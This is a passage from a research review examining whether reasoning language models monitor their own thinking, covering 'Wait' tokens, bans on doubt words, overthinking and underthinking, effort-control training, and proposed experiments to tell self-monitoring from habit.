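| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but its lead over "Hmm" comes from a single AIME problem. Adding some word rather than none makes a larger difference. When forced to continue without an added word, the model got 14 more problems wrong on MATH-500 than when it could stop. A word of doubt seems to help the model use the extra text, and the choice of word matters little.

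A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that forcing models to continue by adding "Wait" can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the models repeated their earlier answers, and on some they switched back and forth between answers. One would expect this if the models were made to check their work when they had nothing left to find.

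*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) compiles a list of reflective words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on competition problems and prevents models from producing them. It describes the result as more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. A similar ban by Hwang and colleagues hurt R1-Distill but not s1.1, the successor to s1.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, found larger losses when they blocked words of doubt in two distilled DeepSeek models. Performance fell by 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model and 19% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Some of the loss may come from clumsier writing, because the blocked words include "correct", "check" and "likely", which a model also needs for ordinary mathematics. The models also found other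 ways to express doubt, so banning words does not remove revising, and a model that does well under the ban may still be monitoring itself.

### Whether doubt has to be written down

From results like these, Kim and colleagues conclude that it matters whether a model states its uncertainty, but not which words it uses. They argue that once a calculation has gone wrong, more steps of the same kind add little information about the right answer, while an explicit doubt, such as asking whether the last step is correct, adds a different kind of information. They also claim that an assessment the model never puts into words is "informationally inert".

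They support the first part of this with a formal result. Let H be the uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If doubts arise with a probability of at least p at each step and then reduce the uncertainty by at least δ, the expected number of steps until it falls to a level ε is at most

(H − ε) ÷ (p × δ)

With H = 3, ε = 0.5, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 50 steps. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that doubts reduce uncertainty, which is the disputed point. Doubts that usually lead back to the same mistake would have a δ close to zero.

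An assessment can influence what follows without appearing in the text, because later tokens can draw on the activations at earlier ones. The claim that unwritten assessments have no such influence is therefore too strong. When Cheng and colleagues steered the activations at the end of a proposal without changing its words, the probability of "wait" changed greatly. Huginn, the model that Cui and Ye studied, reversed its answers without writing anything in between.

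Writing a doubt down may help simply because every later step can then use it easily. In principle, the model could work out the doubt again from the earlier text, but the same is true of a subtotal, which is still worth writing down.

To separate the doubts from the reasoning around them, Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 problems with two kinds of traces. The original traces were full of doubt, with "Wait" appearing 77 times in each on average. In the rewritten ones, a model had seen the original trace and produced a clean solution without the hesitation. These are the scores on the 2024 AIME:

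| Traces used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Original | 26.7% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Rewritten by a teacher model | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten by the model itself | 3.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 23.3% |

For three of the four models, the clean traces were far worse than the originals. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Kim and colleagues explain that this model was so unlikely to produce words such as "Wait" that it could not learn to use them well.

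However, the rewritten traces in this experiment lacked failed attempts and the search for a method as well as doubt, because their writer already had a solution. A model trained on them learns to write as if it already had one too. Confident traces of this sort greatly raised accuracy in the chemistry experiment by Aneesh and colleagues, so a lack of doubt is not always harmful. It may be most harmful on problems where the model has to search.

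*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) tests what words of doubt such as "Wait" and "Hmm" depend on by comparing a model's predictions at each token with those it makes when given additional context. The predictions differed about 2 to 7 times as much at "Wait" and "Hmm" as at an average token. Training the model to imitate the predictions it makes with the added context also made words of doubt rarer.

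Unlike steering, this changes the information available to the model through text it can read. The result suggests that words of doubt depend on that information rather than on a fixed habit of writing them in certain places. Some of the difference probably has a simpler cause. More continuations are plausible at the start of a sentence than in the middle of a calculation, so almost any added context would change how the model begins a sentence.

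## Effort: thinking too much, too little, or in proportion

A model that regulates its thinking according to its progress should think longer when that helps. To check whether models do this, researchers need to measure how much thinking a problem requires. The length of a reasoning trace is not an adequate measure, because a model may write pages about an easy problem. Human ratings of difficulty are not much better, because a problem that people find hard may be easy for a particular model.

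### Difficulty relative to a model

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty as the smallest amount of reasoning after which a given model answers it correctly. To measure this, they split a finished trace at its line breaks and, after each step, added a sentence in the model's voice announcing that it suddenly has the answer, which made the model answer immediately. The difficulty is the number of steps before the first correct forced answer, or zero if the model needs no reasoning.

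Any reasoning beyond that point is overthinking. It is verbose if the model keeps its right answer and harmful if the model loses it. Underthinking means stopping too soon or dropping a line of reasoning that would have worked. Suppose a model needs 400 tokens to solve a problem whose answer is 114:

| What the model does | Final answer | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 114 at 400 tokens and stops | 114 | Effort in proportion |
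| Reaches 114 at 400 tokens and checks it until 2,000 | 114 | Verbose overthinking |
| Reaches 114 at 400 tokens, then changes its mind and stops at 2,000 | 96 | Harmful overthinking |
| Stops at 200 tokens | 124 | Underthinking |
| Drops a sound method at 300 tokens, tries four others and stops at 2,000 | 90 | Underthinking |

As the last row shows, a model can underthink and still write a great deal.

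### "2 + 3" and abandoned approaches

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and their colleagues pointed out early on that reasoning models can think too much or too little. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It gave the answer within 39 tokens, then solved the problem twelve more times, including in binary and Roman numerals, and used 901 tokens in all. On this question, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. On three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that reached the right answer.

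Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that wrong responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches of approach. They then used two other models as judges of whether each approach could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge approved.

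Errors by the judges could account for much of this figure. The judges knew the correct answer, and in a validation test they approved about 18% of the approaches that had failed. If such errors were independent, a judge would have a 70% chance of approving at least one approach in a response with six failed ones. One QwQ response contained 25 approaches. The large difference in switching does not depend on these judgments, but a model that was stuck because its approaches were wrong would also switch often.

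### Losing a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues mainly studied models that reason about images, but also tested two models on text alone. The last column of this table is calculated from their results.

| Model and problems | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Wrong final answers that had been right earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
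| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 50% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 80% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 57% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 55% |

Stopping at the first right answer can never lower accuracy, because every trace that ends correctly contains a first right answer. Knowing when to stop this way requires the answer key, so the third accuracy column is an upper bound that no real stopping rule could be expected to reach.

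Guessing raises that ceiling on GPQA, where each question has four options. A model that guessed independently five times would pick the right option at least once 76% of the time. Guessing can hardly explain the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Although the AIME has only 30 problems, these models seem to often reach a right answer and then abandon it.

A model can abandon a right answer without making a monitoring error. If it was only 30% confident when the researchers made it answer, it had good reason to continue. To show that a model ignored its own confidence, researchers would have to measure that confidence at the point where it had the right answer.

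Simple stopping rules give lower accuracy than letting the model finish, even though continuing turns some right answers into wrong ones. In the image experiments, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 to 8.9 steps but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Kang and colleagues also found that stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy.

### Late bursts of backtracking

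Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied where in a trace models revise. They had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 AIME problems 100 times each. The same model, with its thinking switched off, then scored every line of the 6,000 traces for how strongly it backtracked. The researchers counted backtracks as one burst if each began within 500 words of the one before. These are the results for the 2024 problems, with ranges covering three moderate thresholds for what counts as a backtrack:

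| | Traces with a right answer | Traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |
| Traces with any backtrack | 93–96% | almost 100% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Bursts of two or more backtracks | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Lines that backtrack, in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% |

Backtracking early is therefore not a sign of failure, but in wrong traces the model keeps backtracking until the end. The researchers found the same pattern in 11 other combinations of model and problem set, though it was weak on GPQA.

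These averages combine easy and hard problems, and most of the wrong traces come from hard ones. Any sensible stopping rule would also produce some of the contrast at the end of the trace. A model that stops once it has settled on an answer will revise little near the end, while one that never settles will still be revising when it gives up or runs out of tokens.

Early in a trace, the pattern of backtracking is almost useless for predicting whether the trace will end correctly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a filter that discards traces likely to fail. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of the 2024 traces, but 73.5% of the remaining ones ended correctly, compared with 73.2% of all traces. After 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%. If backtracking reflects the model's doubts, its early doubts are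 a poor guide to whether the attempt will succeed.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Several studies that Hu and colleagues review found that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found this pattern across repeated attempts at the same problem, for several AIME problems, so differences in difficulty cannot fully explain it. But an attempt that has gone wrong may run longer because the model attempts to correct it, in which case the error causes the extra length.

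Experiments that control how long a model reasons should be more informative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. On HiToM, a test with questions such as "Where does Anna think that Ben thinks the ball is?", o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. On two simpler tests of the same kind, effort made almost no difference.

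The decline on HiToM may come from a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, so some of the longer traces may have ended before the model could answer. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Qwen3-8B also did much better when the researchers ended its reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer. That could mean that further thinking was harmful, or only that the model now had room to finish.

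Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, offer an explanation that does not involve monitoring. They studied puzzles in which a model has to keep exact track of a changing arrangement, and they argue that the chance of an error grows with every step. With constants that fit GPT-4o, the chance of getting through m steps without an error is at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

The formula gives an accuracy of 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% and 34% on puzzles whose shortest solutions take 10 and 30 moves. This match doesn't independently test the formula, because the researchers estimated its constants from such results. More importantly, m counts the steps in the model's own reasoning, but the researchers used the length of each puzzle's shortest solution as a stand-in. The formula may explain why models fail on longer problems, but the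 study doesn't show that a longer attempt at the same problem is more likely to fail.

### Questions with missing premises

Suppose the pencil problem didn't state the number of pupils. A model whose effort was in proportion to the problem would point this out and stop. According to Hu and colleagues, Chenrui Fan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models detect missing premises early, but then express self-doubt and speculate at length about what the user meant.

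Here the model may notice that something is wrong with the question but fail to stop, which would mean that monitoring works while control fails. An obvious reason is that if every training question has an answer, a model never earns a reward for pointing out that one is missing. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to abstain. However, noticing a missing number is weak evidence that a model monitors its own thinking, because any reader could spot the gap in the question.

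### What length tracks

Models generally write more about harder problems. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, doubt that this shows any sensitivity to difficulty. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest path. The number of operations A* needs gave them an exact measure of each maze's complexity.

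On new mazes from the generator used in training, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces grew longer with maze complexity. On mazes from different generators, this relation weakened or vanished. Even on grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data.

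By the model-relative definition, however, the empty grids were very hard, even though they were easy for A*, so a long trace was not obviously out of proportion. The model had also learned only by imitation, and nothing in its training rewarded it for stopping at the right time, as reinforcement learning might. The experiment does show that imitation alone can produce a match between trace length and complexity.

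Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's activations can be used to predict the length of its reasoning before it has written anything. They trained a probe on the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, and for one of the distilled DeepSeek models, the predicted and actual numbers of reasoning tokens had a correlation of 0.84. They also subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from those for harder ones, and the resulting vector was longer for more difficult problems. Adding this vector to the activations lengthened the reasoning and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, largely by changing the probability of the token that ends it. On easy questions, the models could reason much less and remain as accurate.

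Sheng and colleagues describe this as planning. A more cautious interpretation is that the model's activations distinguish questions that lead to long traces from those that don't. Another model given the same questions might predict trace lengths nearly as well.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Sheng and colleagues tested their probe on held-out problems from MATH, and reasoning models train on a great deal of similar material. Palod and colleagues would expect length to track difficulty on such familiar problems. The early signal might itself represent resemblance to training problems that had long solutions.

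### Effort set in advance and effort adjusted on the way

A student may read an exam question and allow ten minutes for it, or she may plan to spend two minutes but keep going because her results don't agree. Only the second case requires her to monitor her progress.

The signal that Sheng and colleagues found is the kind that sets effort in advance. Every attempt at a question has the same activations before the first token, so the signal cannot predict which attempts will contain a slip. It is a problem cue in the earlier list of explanations. It might resemble the early feeling of knowing that people get from a question's familiarity, but it cannot meet the first working condition for procedural metacognition.

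A correlation of 0.84 also leaves room for adjustment, since it accounts for about 71% of the variation in length. The other 29% includes any changes the model makes in response to its progress, along with the effects of random sampling and the probe's own errors. Cheng and colleagues showed that changing the activations at an answer proposal can lengthen or shorten the rest of a trace, so models can adjust their effort partway through a trace, but it is less clear how much they do so without intervention.

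### How people spend effort

Koriat distinguishes two reasons why people spend longer on a task, one linked to higher confidence and the other to lower. In goal-driven effort, a student works longer on a question because it carries more marks, and she becomes more confident as she does. In data-driven effort, she takes longer because the question is hard, and she treats the extra time as a sign that she may be wrong.

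In 2014 the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed the diminishing criterion model, in which people also require less confidence in an answer the longer they think about it. Suppose a person's threshold starts at 90% and drops by 5 points a minute. If she is 80% sure after one minute, she continues, but if she is still 80% sure after two, she stops. An answer given with little confidence after long thought can therefore come from someone who was monitoring her progress throughout.

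Reasoning traces resemble data-driven effort in that longer ones are more often wrong. The resemblance is superficial unless the model's confidence also falls as effort increases across attempts at the same problem. Hard problems require more writing, whether or not the model treats the extra length as a sign of anything. A user's effort setting corresponds to marks on an exam. If models followed Koriat's pattern, their confidence would rise when the user asked for more effort and fall as traces got longer at the same setting.

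The evidence that models use a diminishing criterion is mostly anecdotal. The traces in which Cheng and colleagues' models stopped out of resignation would fit it, though a model could have learned such remarks from human writing. But training with a token limit could produce a genuinely falling criterion, because a model that runs out of tokens loses the reward for an answer it already had.

The earlier arithmetic of checking can be extended to show this. Suppose again that a check repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones, and let r be the chance that the model runs out of tokens during the check. With no other cost, checking pays only if the probability that the current answer is right is below

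0.3(1 − r) ÷ (1 − 0.69(1 − r))

This threshold is 97% when there is no risk of running out of space, 71% when the risk is 10%, and 54% when it is 20%. A model that learned to respond to both its confidence and the remaining space would accept less certain answers near the limit. A model that just became more likely to stop as the trace grew would also give less certain answers later, so lower confidence at later stopping points would not be enough to show that a model uses a confidence threshold.

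People also allocate effort badly, even when they monitor their thinking. Thomas Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio found in 1988 that students who spent much more time on difficult items often gained almost nothing from it, which they called the "labor-in-vain effect". People who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question stop too soon because their answer feels right. A model that writes 13 solutions to 2 + 3 is wasting effort, but it may still have a signal of its confidence. The waste could come from the rule that uses this signal to decide when to stop, especially if training never penalised length.

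### Training models to think in proportion

The simplest remedy is to reward shorter answers. Chen, Xu and their colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem and taught QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shortened correct responses over its longest ones. On MATH-500, this cut its output by 48.6% without lowering accuracy. Because this kind of training compares attempts at the same problem, it could teach a model to stop when the current attempt is going well, but it could equally teach the model to write less about everything.

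To avoid shortening the reasoning on hard problems too, some developers make the reward depend on difficulty. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, first have a strong model answer each training question, and rate the question as harder if the response is long or wrong. A correct answer then earns 1 minus a penalty:

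penalty = min(0.5, length ÷ 9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8)

Length is measured in tokens, and difficulty runs from 0.2 to 1.8. For a response of 3,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.33 on the easiest questions and 0.87 on the hardest. As printed, the formula therefore penalises length more on hard questions, although the stated aim is to protect them from being shortened too much. Wan and colleagues report that the method reduced redundant tokens without loss of performance, but this formula would not explain any extra effort on hard problems.

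Even with a better formula, a difficulty rating of this kind would be the same for every attempt at a question. Adding it to an ordinary length penalty therefore gives the model a reason to recognise hard questions, but no further reason to recognise when an attempt is going wrong.

Other developers train a model to choose whether to think at all. Caldarella and colleagues tested one such model, DualMind-VLM, which reasons about images. It averaged 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for a model trained to think more, and the two were almost equally accurate (66.3% and 66.6%). *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes another model trained for fast and slow thinking, which writes its shortest traces on easy samples and its longest on hard ones. But in that paper, a sample counts as hard if both this model and a comparison model got it wrong. Since wrong answers tend to come with long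 traces anyway, the result does not show that the model recognised the hard samples.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) counter underthinking by training models to persist. They find where a model switches approach by looking for words such as "alternatively" or a spike in entropy. They make the model continue with the approach it abandoned by blocking words such as "wait" and "but". If the continuation reaches the right answer, they train the model to prefer it to what it originally wrote. This tests directly whether an abandoned approach could have worked, without relying on a judge's opinion.

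Across four models, the training reduced token use by 19% to 35% on average and raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. It also helped on programming problems, although the training problems were all mathematical. Peng and colleagues describe the method as selective, but they discard every case in which persisting failed, so the training pairs contain no example in which switching was the better choice. The models may have learned to recognise promising approaches, or just to switch less often, which would help any model that switches too much.

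### Who sets the effort

In products, how much a model thinks may depend on the user, a separate program or the model itself. OpenAI's o3 let developers choose an effort level. When the company later launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. With Anthropic's Claude, the developer chooses a setting and the model decides how much to think within it.

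A user, a router or the model itself can decide how much the model reasons, but only the model's own choice is a candidate for procedural metacognition. A user who selects high effort has made the decision for the model. A router may judge difficulty well, but it does so before the reasoning starts and is separate from the model that does the reasoning. Even the model's own choice may depend entirely on the question. When Claude skips thinking for a simple greeting, it needs no information about how its thinking is going. It would need that information to continue past its usual stopping point because two of its calculations disagree.

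## Experiments that would tell monitoring from habit

When a model writes "wait" after a shaky sum, the cause may be habit, a cue in the question, a slip it can read in its own text, competition between possible next words, or an internal confidence signal. Nearly every result so far fits at least two of these explanations. To separate them, researchers need experiments for which they predict different outcomes, and seven look feasible with open models:

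| Test | Surface habit | Problem cues | Reading its own text | Response competition | Confidence signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models read the same trace | Revising does not pick out errors | It does not pick out the faulty attempts at a question | The writer does no better than an equally able reader | The writer may do better | The writer does better |
| Many attempts at one question | Revising is unrelated to confidence | Unrelated | Related only where the text shows a slip | Related only through the weakness of ordinary next words | Related even after allowing for both |
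| Harder wording, same accuracy | No change | More revising if the wording resembles hard training problems | No change | More revising where ordinary next words weaken | More revising, if the signal depends on fluency |
| Ban on revision markers | Revising stops, or returns after sound and faulty steps alike | It returns on the same questions, at no particular step | It returns after visible slips | Another word fills the gap, and a revision need not follow | It returns where confidence is low |
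| An unfamiliar way to express doubt | No sensible use | Sensible use on familiar kinds of question | Sensible use only when there is working to read | Sensible use only if the new response competes with answers | Sensible use |
| Reward for checking at low confidence | Same result as a reward for random checks | The model learns which questions to check, not which attempts | It improves as much on other models' errors | It checks more, but only where next words are weak | It learns to check its own shaky attempts |
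| Small changes to confidence | No effect | No effect | Effect only through a state that registers visible slips | Effect only through the strength of next words | Effect even with those strengths held fixed |

### A sensitivity that proves nothing yet

Suppose a model revises after 60% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones. The measure d′, which Kou and colleagues applied to "wait", then gives

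d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.45) = 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38

The model is evidently not revising at random, but this number doesn't reveal where it gets the information. To find out, an experimenter could give the same questions and traces, cut off at the same answers, to a second model of similar ability and let it decide whether to revise. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Who reads the traces | Revises wrong answers | Revises right answers | d′ |
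|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | 60% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Outside reader, first outcome | 65% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Outside reader, second outcome | 52% | 47% | 0.13 |

If the outside reader scores 0.44, the writer's information was available to anyone from the question and the text, so we need not suppose a private signal. If the reader scores only 0.13, the writer is using something that this reader could not find on the page. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a large experiment. With 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so if the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.25 would be less than two standard errors of the difference.

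### Own errors and borrowed ones

A fairer version of this test uses two models, each of which reads its own traces and the other's. Suppose they score 0.9 and 0.8 on their own traces, and 0.8 and 0.7 on each other's. The average advantage on their own traces is then

(0.9 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.1

Crossing the models in this way cancels out general differences in how well they read and how obvious their errors are. An advantage of zero would count against monitoring, but not decisively, because the gap in knowledge that causes an error can also hide it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after adjustments for lenient judges and for errors that were hard to spot. A private signal of doubt would have to outweigh this handicap before it produced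 any advantage.

The choice of outside reader matters too. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict its own behaviour better than a very different model can just because it resembles itself more. They therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would explain, and their comparisons included models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. They asked 21 models questions about grammar and likely next words, compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences and words, and found no such advantage. But a nearly identical model is a severe control, because it may struggle in the same places as the original and so have much the same private signal.

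Two related experiments concern whether a model can predict its own success. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, and did so better than Llama itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations were about 5% better for factual knowledge but no better for mathematics. The probes read the activations before the model attempted an answer, so they could not have detected a mistake in a particular attempt.

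Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to the test in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* because they used whole traces. They showed traces to four open reasoning models, half of them altered, and asked the models to judge whether each trace had been changed, after warning them that it might have been. The models did only slightly better than chance, often even when half the trace was missing, and no better with their own traces than with those of other models. This is good evidence that the models do not recognise their own reasoning. But an altered trace isn't necessarily wrong, and a model that fails to recognise its own style could still detect that a calculation had gone wrong.

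The best-known experiment on own and borrowed errors found a difference in the opposite direction from the one monitoring predicts. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. When the user's message gave 1 + 1 as 3, one model corrected it. When the same sentence stood in the model's reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui measured the difference as

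blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but 20% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could already correct many of these errors but didn't begin to do so without the prompt.

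The result seems to reflect training data more than self-knowledge. The typical example in the ordinary instruction data that Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "but", whereas the typical examples in two collections of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning one Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and sometimes negative. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of school arithmetic problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when the error was in the user's message.

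Tsui's experiment cannot show whether models have a private signal, because the model had not made the mistake in either case. The cases differed only in whose turn the mistake was labelled as and where it appeared in the conversation. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as a user's mistakes, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections may be luck, since a new attempt at a question sometimes succeeds where an earlier one failed.

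### Different attempts at one question

A d′ of 0.38 can arise without any sensitivity to errors if the experimenter pools easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each, and a model gets 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones wrong. It revises 39% of its answers to easy questions and 63% of its answers to hard ones, whether they are right or wrong. Overall, it revises 60% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones.

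To remove this effect, researchers can sample many attempts at the same question and measure the model's confidence right after each proposed answer, before it writes the next word. They should also control for an outside reader's judgment of the text, the position in the trace, and how strong the ordinary next words are. If revision were then unrelated to confidence across attempts at the same question, that would be strong evidence against monitoring. The model should get each question right about half the time, so that the attempts are likely to include both right and wrong answers. Five attempts at such a question include both 94% of the time, compared with 23% for a question the model gets right 95% of the time.

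Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a probe to predict errors from activations and sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts had higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong attempts scored 0.30 standard deviations lower, a difference well within chance. Only 14 problems produced both right and wrong attempts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

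They also compared their probe with a text classifier. After the first step of reasoning, the probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.79 and the classifier 0.59. They interpret the gap as error awareness that the model conceals. But the classifier used only word frequencies, so it could not do arithmetic, and it saw only the first step, while the model's activations also reflect the question. A capable language model given the question and the first step would be a much stronger baseline.

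When Yuan and colleagues steered the models with the error signal or replaced activations from wrong attempts with activations from right ones, accuracy hardly improved and sometimes collapsed. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". This conclusion is too broad for the question of monitoring, because they tested whether changing the signal improves answers, not whether it makes the model revise. The signal could cause a model to check its work even if the check fails to correct the answer.

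### Harder wording

People's confidence in a statement falls when it is hard to process, even if it is no less likely to be true. To test a model for a similar effect, an experiment could reword problems with rarer words or tangled sentences and compare them with versions of the same length in familiar wording. The rewording would have to leave the accuracy of the model's first answers unchanged, since an increase in revising would otherwise only reflect an increase in errors. A model that monitored fluency would make more unnecessary checks on the harder wording. If the model revised its answers equally often on both versions, that would count against a signal based on fluency, but not against one that tracked accuracy more directly.

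Nobody seems to have published a clean experiment of this kind. In the nearest one, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) changed the first word of the trace in small distilled DeepSeek models. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long traces full of backtracking, while starting with "To" tended to produce a straight run of steps. On sums in unfamiliar number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, the models mostly didn't backtrack on their own, and making them start with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%.

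The first word also changed accuracy, so this result is not a test of fluency. It does support a role for habit, since "Okay" carries no information about whether the model is going wrong. The first word could also confound the wording experiment. If tangled wording happened to make the model open with "Okay" instead of "To", the extra backtracking might look like a response to difficulty. Experimenters should therefore fix the first few words of the trace.

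### Taking the words away

Researchers ban a word by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Kou and colleagues reran two published bans, one covering 17 words and the other 35. Most such experiments measure accuracy and length, but where the model starts revising again is more useful for telling monitoring from habit.

One could ban "wait" and similar markers, then restart finished traces from points where the model nearly always writes "wait" and from points where it never does. A judge who did not know which points were which would mark whether the next few sentences revised anything. A separate ban on equally common words, such as "so" and "now", would control for the damage that any ban does to the writing. If revision disappeared along with the markers, the words themselves would have been causing it, as Tsui's experiment with "Wait" suggests they can.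 If the model still revised, and did so equally often at both kinds of point, the markers would not have reflected any state of the model.

So far there are only hints that revisions return in the right places when words like "wait" are blocked. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that "wait" tends to have a lower probability when it opens a check that merely confirms an earlier result. Its method blocks the word only when that probability is low, up to about 0.3. In one of its examples, a different word then started a reflection that the model needed. This fits Kim and colleagues' observation that models find other ways to express doubt when such words are banned, but neither paper compares where the revisions occur.

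If backtracking returned at the same places, that would rule out a habit tied to particular words. The model could still be checking out of habit after every finished sum, or finding errors by reading its own text, so experimenters would also need to compare those places with the model's confidence and with an outside reader's judgments.

### A new way to express doubt

Kornell's monkeys kept betting sensibly when their task changed from perception to memory, which suggests they had learned something more general than a response to particular pictures. A language model is trained on so much human writing about doubt that its own expressions of doubt are poor evidence of this general ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model an arbitrary response to use depending on its confidence.

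Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built two games on this principle. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. For example, a model might get 90% of one half of the questions right and 30% of the other half, while the teammate gets 50% of both. The model would score 60% alone, but the team would score 70% if the model passed on only its weaker half. A model can achieve this gain by using a sense of its own confidence or by recognising the kinds of question that are hard for it.

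Ackerman controlled for recognisable difficulty using the question's subject, its length, human difficulty ratings and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Many of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, still tended to answer the questions they had got right in an earlier test. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

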